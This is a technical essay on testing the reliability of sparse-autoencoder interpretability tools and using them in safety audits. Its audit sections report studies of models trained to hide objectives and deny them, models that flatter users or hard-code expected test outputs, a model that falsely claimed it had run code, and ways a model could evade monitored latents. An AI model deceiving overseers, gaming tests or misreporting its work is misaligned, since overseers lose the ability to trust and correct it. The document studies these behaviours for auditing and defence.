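Retraining an SAE with a new seed can reveal mistakes that depend on chance, but not mistakes that the training objective rewards. For example, hedging tilted the punctuation latent towards question marks. Because the tilt lowered the reconstruction error, successful training from any seed would produce it. Likewise, an L0 that is too low can make SAEs from every seed combine the same correlated features, and a temporal prior can bias them all towards slow latents.

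Spike sorters can share biases too. According to Magland and colleagues, developers used the same SpikeForest data to improve four of the six sorters in the SpikeInterface comparison, so agreement between these four is weaker evidence than agreement between independently developed methods. The simulation may also have made agreement look too reliable, since its neurons fired independently and its noise was Gaussian. In a real recording, electrode movement could mislead several sorters in the same way.

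A shared seed can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains why another study found matching latents in neighbouring layers of these SAEs.

Comparing methods with different assumptions is a better test than changing the seed. If an SAE with a temporal prior, an SAE without one, and independent component analysis all find the same direction, the temporal prior cannot be the only reason it was found. Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret, because one of them may be worse at finding that feature.

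### What random weights can achieve

A high score means little if an analysis of noise would produce the same score. In Hyvärinen's formal version of this comparison, researchers whiten two data sets, run independent component analysis on each, and measure how similar the components are across the two. They then replace the rotations found by the analysis with random ones and measure the similarity again. If a real component is more similar across the data sets than almost all of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

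Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison for SAEs by preventing part of each network from learning. One baseline kept the decoder's random starting directions fixed. Another kept the encoder's weights fixed. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let each direction move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. For each test, they compared the ordinary SAE with the best baseline:

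| Test | Ordinary SAE | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: can a language model predict when a latent fires from a description of it? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: can one latent identify a concept, such as the language of a text? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: can changing latents alter one fact about a city but leave other facts alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The probing row used a baseline with a fixed decoder, and the editing row used one with a soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. Across all models and layers, the ordinary SAE was significantly better than the baseline in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. It was better at reconstruction in all 30. The results show that these tests separate learned from random directions poorly, but they don't show that training achieves nothing.

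The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. An unrelated direction in Gemma-2-2B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The latent can therefore learn a good deal about the feature while staying close to its random start. Korznikov and colleagues varied the limit, and the results for BatchTopK SAEs fit this explanation:

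| Required similarity to the random start | Highest possible similarity to a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (fixed) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Editing works nearly as well with partly learned directions as with fully learned ones, but clearly worse with entirely random ones. Probing hardly depends on the decoder, as expected, because a probe reads the latents' activity, which comes from the encoder, and the encoder was trained in every row. The fixed-encoder baseline did worse on probing, at 0.64. This is still above the 0.50 expected from guessing, because with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will follow a concept by chance.

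The seed experiments provide evidence that SAEs do learn specific directions, because 30 to 75% of latents in ordinary SAEs reached the similarity threshold of 0.7. Two SAEs with different fixed random decoders would have almost no directions in common. In two soft-frozen SAEs, even latents that both point as far as possible towards the same feature would typically have a similarity of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

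Another useful control changes the language model instead of the SAE. In a 2025 study cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and others trained SAEs on language models with random weights and still obtained plausible descriptions of the latents. This is the closest counterpart to running independent component analysis on pure noise. For a claim about time, the corresponding controls are shuffled text and running averages of a standard SAE's latents.

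### Testing the quality scores

Neuroscientists also give each unit quality scores, such as how well its spikes separate from those of other units. These scores need testing too, because some of them, as Rey and colleagues note, assume that spike shapes follow a Gaussian distribution and are less meaningful when the shapes don't.

Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* does this for SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Two of its tests performed badly enough that he advises against using them:

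- **Spurious correlation removal** trains a classifier on data where two traits always occur together, for example where every doctor is a man. It then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** switches off the latents most important for recognising one class, such as one profession, and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work.

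When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so untrained SAEs scored higher than trained ones. On simulated activations with known features, the first score became negatively correlated with true quality when the test removed many latents. Ghosh and colleagues found that the second score barely differed between SAEs trained on 5 million tokens and those trained on 500 million.

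The audit also measured noise by running each test five times on the same SAE with different seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs must differ by about 3.9s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
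| Probing with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The third row is relevant to the frozen baselines, which Korznikov and colleagues evaluated with SAEBench's five-data-set version of probing. One run per SAE could not reliably distinguish 0.72 from 0.69. The same kind of test is far more precise with many more data sets.

These limits cover only the randomness of the test, and training adds more. On the editing test, the scores of Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.05 across training seeds, while the gap between these SAEs and the best baseline was 0.01.

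Chanin then compared four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of nested groups, with three training seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 measures separated the versions more clearly than chance would. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, which earlier simulations had shown to be a poor guide to whether an SAE recovers the true features. The other three were the larger probing test with one latent, the same test with five latents, and one of the editing scores.

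The four versions may have been about equally good, in which case a test should not separate them. But the tests also ranked them inconsistently. The average rank correlation between measures was only 0.08 for these similar SAEs, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that Chanin deliberately made very different. On many measures, a different version also scored highest for each training seed. A researcher who trained each version once and chose the highest-scoring one would mostly be choosing by luck.

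### An order for the checks

The checks are easiest to interpret if researchers test the scores first, then the dictionary, and finally the individual latents they want to rely on:

| Step | What passing it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat each score on the same SAE, and drop any that get worse with training | A difference larger than the noise is real | The score may not measure whether latents match features |
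| 2. Train several ordinary SAEs and several frozen baselines, and compare their scores | The score depends on something the SAE learned | The SAE may have learned only part of each direction |
| 3. Compare the ordinary SAEs with one another and with a method that makes different assumptions | The latent does not depend on one seed or one prior | All the methods may share a bias |
| 4. Try to break the label with inserted words, paraphrases and counterexamples | The label survived these particular attempts | Another kind of text may still break it |

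The second step comes before the third partly because it requires several ordinary SAEs with different seeds, which the third step can reuse. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one GPU. Ma and colleagues needed about an hour to find 100 candidates and test them with inserted words, and about two more hours for the counterexamples. An auditor who has only a published dictionary and cannot retrain it can still do the first and last steps.

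A latent that fails the third step may still be worth investigating. The auditor can check whether dictionaries trained with other seeds cover the same region with different latents and then test the region as a whole.

A latent can also pass all four steps and still have the wrong direction. The tilted punctuation latent fires on the right tokens, reappears with every seed and has an accurate label, but increasing it would also make the model more likely to produce question marks. Every step starts from an existing latent, so none can reveal a feature the dictionary has missed.

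## Using a dictionary as evidence in a safety audit

Auditors have mostly used SAEs to suggest what might be wrong with a model, and then confirmed the suspicion in other ways. It is harder to conclude from a dictionary that nothing is wrong, because the dictionary may lack a latent for the feature involved in the problem.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to earn high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). The tools in the experiment included behavioural tests, analysis of training data and SAEs (Wu and Che, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, 2026). *Behavioural Assurance Cannot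 Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without data access. But that comparison involves only four teams and mixes the effect of the tools with the effect of the data. The experiment shows that an audit with SAEs among its tools can succeed, but not how much the SAEs contributed.

People cannot replay such a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench replaces them with an agent, a language model that investigates by itself and can start afresh with each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each copy learned its behaviour either from conversations that demonstrate it or from documents that describe it. It then learned not to confess,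 either by imitating evasive answers or through KTO, a method that also penalises confessions. The combinations give 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and tool. These are some of the results:

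| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes in the user's place, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs helped the agent little on any type of model. They helped most on a model that criticises proposals to regulate AI, where the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons, but this was the best result from 56 models, so it could still be due to chance. That is less likely because the SAE latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy. Even on this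 model, the agent did better with three other tools, identifying the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs with each.

This tests one way of using SAEs, and several things could have gone wrong before the agent saw any latents. The tool recorded activations on 50 general questions, which might never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. It then listed the 50 most active latents at each token and dropped tokens whose latents had no common theme. Goodfire released the SAEs for the original Llama model a year before AuditBench, so they could represent a newly trained behaviour only through concepts that the original model already had.

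The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE's list included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve.

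### Comparing a new model with familiar ones

Wu and Che try to make unusual latents easier to notice by first removing whatever a new model has in common with others. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the same text through four reference models and train one shared set of latents, z, to reconstruct the activations of all four.
2. Fit a linear decoder, D, that predicts the new model's activation, h, from those latents.
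3. Train a separate SAE on the part that the prediction misses, r = h − Dz.

To test this, they trained versions of Mistral and Qwen, two models with 7 billion parameters, to promote a fictional dessert, defend ancient astronomy or advocate a parody religion. In all six runs, three for each model, the SAE's top-ranked latent represented the planted objective. On Mistral, the highest-ranked latent representing the objective was 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder trained on two models.

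The ranking came from comparing answers that displayed the objective with answers that did not. An auditor who can sort answers this way has already found the behaviour. So the result is evidence that the method can locate a known behaviour inside the model, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. The advantage over the ordinary SAE is also smaller than it looks, since an auditor willing to read 20 of that SAE's latents would have reached its relevant latent, which ranked 12th.

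The reference models' prediction left 59% of the variance unexplained in the original Mistral and 73% in the original Qwen, so r contains far more than hidden objectives, and a latent found in it is not necessarily suspicious. In Qwen, r included latents for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments. Wu and Che caution that a different set of reference models might have shared this framing, in which case it would not have stood out. For the same reason, an auditor could miss a serious problem that all the reference models share.

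### Finding a flaw in training data

A dictionary can also help an auditor examine a model's training data. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example using a public Anthropic data set in which people chose the more harmless of two answers. For each latent, Bhalla and colleagues compared its average activity on chosen answers with its average on rejected ones.

Many of the latents that were more active on rejected answers had labels clearly related to harm, such as crime or violent behaviour. Others concerned formal language, quotations and transition words, which have no clear connection with harm. Reading the answers showed why these latents were also more active on rejected answers. People often had to choose between a harmful answer and a useless one, and they consistently chose the useless one. The useless answer was often a single irrelevant sentence, while the harmful answer was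 longer and contained quotations and references. A model trained on these choices might therefore learn to prefer short, unhelpful answers.

This use of an SAE is convincing because anyone can check the result by counting the words in both sets of answers, without having to trust the latents. The dictionary led the researchers to a question they had not thought to ask. A Matryoshka SAE, which lacks the temporal loss, instead gave latents for things like bicycle parts and data management. However, this was one data set, and with 16,000 latents some differences will arise by chance, so a lead like this needs checking on answers that were not used to find it.

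Bhalla and colleagues concede that where a harm is well known and easy to measure, supervised methods may work as well as SAEs or better. Seth and Sankarapu cite results in which simple supervised probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic cases of concealment, while flagging 1% of honest ones. An auditor who can collect examples of the harm should usually start with a probe and keep the dictionary for problems nobody has listed.

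### What laboratories use in 2026

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, reports that accompany new models. In April 2026, Anthropic used SAEs in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, describes an SAE trained on activations about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic selected the latents that mattered most to the model's output using gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change in each latent.

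By September, Anthropic was using a different tool for this work, natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on them in the section on model internals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model writes a short description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. An NLA replaces the dictionary with English sentences, which an auditor can read without labeling any latents.

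In one example from the September card, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won "in my runs". It could not run code in that session. The NLA's descriptions at those tokens referred to an invented experiment. The transcript confirms that the results were false, but not that the model represented them as false. Anthropic mostly applied the method to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so these findings help explain known incidents but are little evidence of how many others there were.

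Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out a problem that SAE users will recognise: an NLA's description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Anthropic's NLAs explain about 60 to 80% of the variance, but this figure measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, not whether the descriptions are accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their main findings by other methods. In one check, they edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and converted the edit into a change in the activation. The model produced the new rhyme about half the time.

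Research priorities have moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking models into interpretable components, but now gives more attention to monitoring activations and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move towards practical safety problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives one reason: simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's study of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers also continue to develop other tools, such as the improved Jacobian lens described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which uses a linear map to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

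These sources cover only what two laboratories chose to publish. They suggest that SAEs are now one tool among several, and that an auditor in late 2026 should be ready to assess evidence from NLAs and probes by the same standards.

### Claiming that a property is present

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" fires while a model answers a customer. To treat this as evidence of deception, the auditor needs to know how often the latent fires on deceptive answers and how often on honest ones. The auditor can get both rates from labelled examples, and can use counterexamples like those Ma and colleagues used for "reasoning" latents to find what else activates the latent.

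As with rare features, false alarms can outnumber correct detections when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe as accurate as the ones above, which detects 97% of deceptive answers and falsely flags 1% of honest ones, would flag 97 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct, so the auditor has to read the flagged answers or test them in some other way.

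A model can also represent a concept without acting on it. A deception latent may fire because the model is summarising a novel about a swindler. In the AuditBench example, the latents showed only that AI regulation was a relevant topic. The evidence that the model opposed regulation came from its answers when the agent asked about specific policies. When a latent only provides a lead like this, it matters little whether the latent would reappear with another seed. It matters more if the auditor's conclusion rests on the latent alone.

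### Claiming that a latent causes the behaviour

A causal claim requires an intervention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes one using 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answered correctly. Adding a statement of harmful intent to each question lowered accuracy to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Reducing a single crosscoder latent for refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The experiment shows that changing this latent's direction has a large effect on the answers. The evidence would be stronger still if equally large changes along other directions had much less effect.

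Wu and Che's intervention on planted objectives is harder to interpret. They suppressed the six directions that best distinguished answers with the objective, and the rate of promotion fell from 100% to zero. Ordinary answers served as controls, but their rate was zero both before and after, so it could not reveal damage to the model. Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic, and a generic answer would not mention a fictional dessert. Suppressing six random directions equally strongly and grading the quality of all the answers would help to show whether the intervention removed the objective specifically or just made the answers generic.

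The experiment on the original Qwen had a more informative control. Suppression reduced refusals on a set of political questions from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on social questions from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 requests about mathematics, code, recipes and weather hardly changed. This makes general damage a less likely explanation, although the directions could still affect political behaviour that the test did not measure.

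A successful intervention on a latent doesn't confirm its label, because intervening on a hedged latent also changes the other features mixed into it. If the intervention fails, that is weak evidence that the concept has no effect, because the concept may be split between several latents, as punctuation was. To rule out a cause, an auditor should repeat the intervention with the whole group of related latents, or with a direction from a supervised probe.

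### Claiming that a property is absent

Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot provide it, because a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same answers as a model without one. A search of the model's internals could in principle distinguish the two. If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a hidden objective if one existed.

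Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 have a certain hidden feature. The prior probability for any one of them is then 0.20. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. If it detects the feature 9% of the time, it finds 18 of the 200 and misses 182. Finding nothing therefore leaves 982 models, and 182 of them still have the feature. In general, for a prior probability p and a detection rate d,

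P(feature present, given no finding) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Detection rate | Models with the feature but no finding | All models with no finding | Probability that the feature is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 182 | 982 | 0.185 |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 0.111 |
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 0.024 |
| 99% | 2 | 802 | 0.002 |

At 9% recovery, an empty search result barely changes the auditor's estimate, whereas at 90% it would be substantial evidence. The 9% figure is not unusually pessimistic, since three of the four SAEs recovered no more than that in the simulation with uneven firing rates.

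The detection rate covers the whole investigation, of which the dictionary is only one part. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the dictionary has a suitable latent and, given success at each earlier stage, a 70% chance that the auditor's text activates the feature, an 80% chance that the latent fires, and a 50% chance that the auditor recognises its meaning. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 17%, and finding nothing lowers the probability that the model has the feature only from 0.20 to 0.17. To reach 90% overall, each of the four stages would have to succeed about 97% of the time. AuditBench showed that recognition can fail even when the relevant latent is on the list.

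An auditor can estimate the search's detection rate only by testing it on known features, and these need to resemble the suspected one. Suppose a benchmark has 90 common features, of which the search finds 98%, and 10 rare ones, of which it finds 20%. The average detection rate is 90%. If a suspected feature has a 0.2 probability of being present before the search, and the search doesn't find it, using the average rate lowers that probability to 0.024. For a rare feature, the correct figure is 0.167. The known features also need to match the suspected one in strength and duration, especially if the dictionary has a temporal prior.

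The size of the test matters too. If an auditor plants 20 suitable features and finds all of them, the true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%. The probability after an empty search would then be 0.034 instead of nearly zero.

A second dictionary helps only if it misses different features from the first. Two dictionaries that each detect half of all features will together detect 75% if their errors are independent, which lowers the probability to 0.06. If both miss the same features, the probability stays at 0.11. Two SAEs that differ only in their seeds will probably give a result in between, because training pushes both to leave out rare features.

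A concealed property may be unlike anything in the test, and training a model to hide something could also change how the model represents it. In AuditBench, tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and on evasive answers. On models with the stricter KTO training, the agent's average success was about 3.5 points lower with the same tools than with chat alone. These figures measure the agent's success, not the recovery of features, but they show that performance on one kind of hidden behaviour may not carry over to another.

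The auditor can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the hidden feature resembles the test features, with a detection rate of 90%, and a 30% chance that it does not, with a rate of 9%. The combined detection rate is about 66%. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the feature exists is then 0.08, more than three times the figure obtained using the test's 90% rate alone. The auditor should state the 70% openly, because it is a judgement that no benchmark can supply.

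### What an audit report should state

Careful neuroscientists describe a spike sorter's output in enough detail for others to judge it. An audit report could do the same for its dictionary:

| Neuroscience practice | Counterpart in an audit report |
|---|---|
| Name the probe, the recording site and the exact sorter release | The model version and layer, and the dictionary's training data, size, L0 and seed |
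| Describe the animals, the task and the length of the recording | The text the auditor searched, and whether it was likely to trigger the suspected behaviour |
| State the rules for accepting or rejecting units | How many latents the auditor examined, how they were ranked, and who or what wrote the labels |
| Estimate the share of false spikes in each important unit | The false alarm rate of each latent that supports a conclusion |
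| Compare several sorters or repeated runs | Whether those latents reappear with other seeds and methods |
| Report accuracy on known neurons by signal strength and firing rate | Detection rates for known features by rarity, strength and duration, beside those of a supervised probe |

An audit report needs a separate entry for interventions, because passive neural recordings have no equivalent. Wu and Che recommend reporting the interventions and their side effects, along with the reference models, prompts and rules for selecting latents.

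With this information, an auditor could replace "we found no evidence of a hidden objective" with a more useful statement, such as "We searched two million tokens at one layer. The same procedure found 14 of 20 planted features that fire on one token in 100,000. If a hidden objective resembles those features, our result lowers its probability from 0.20 to 0.07." A reader who disagrees with the 0.20 prior or doubts the resemblance can redo the calculation.

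### Whether to require it

The main argument for making such reports compulsory is that a search that finds nothing has no clear meaning without a detection rate. Developers also have an incentive to publish the dictionary or score that makes their model look safest, and a fixed list of required items would make this harder. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the inference. An independent party cannot reproduce a search if the report omits the dictionary's version and the searched text. Most of the items take almost no work to report, because the auditor already has the information.

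Unlike the other measurements, detection rates take a lot of compute, because planting features means training a new SAE each time. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed for a small model, twenty repetitions would occupy one GPU for ten days, and a frontier model would need much more. A test that takes less compute is to write passages containing rare but known concepts and count how often the existing dictionary has a latent for them. This gives less control over feature strength, but it uses features that the model learned by itself.

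Publication also has risks. A developer who knows which latents an auditor monitors could train a model, even unintentionally, to behave badly without activating them. Developers may also optimise for a compulsory score, as researchers may for the refractory check in spike sorting. Both problems are smaller if an independent evaluator chooses the test features and receives the full details in confidence, while the public report gives the detection rates and the scope of the search.

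A rule written only for SAEs would soon be out of date, as Anthropic's change of tools between April and September shows. It could also push developers towards methods with no reporting requirement. Seth and Sankarapu's proposals for evidence from model internals include linear probes, interventions on activations, and comparisons before and after training, but not SAEs. A better rule would apply to any method used to claim that a property is absent, including NLAs. Šekrst and Geld warn that regulators may treat the lack of a worrying explanation as proof of innocence.

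The requirement should also depend on how the auditor uses the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues did not need a detection rate to report the length bias, because word counts could confirm it. An auditor reporting a lead like that should only have to identify the dictionary, describe the search and publish the follow-up test. A developer who cites an empty search as a reason to release a model should also have to provide the detection rate.
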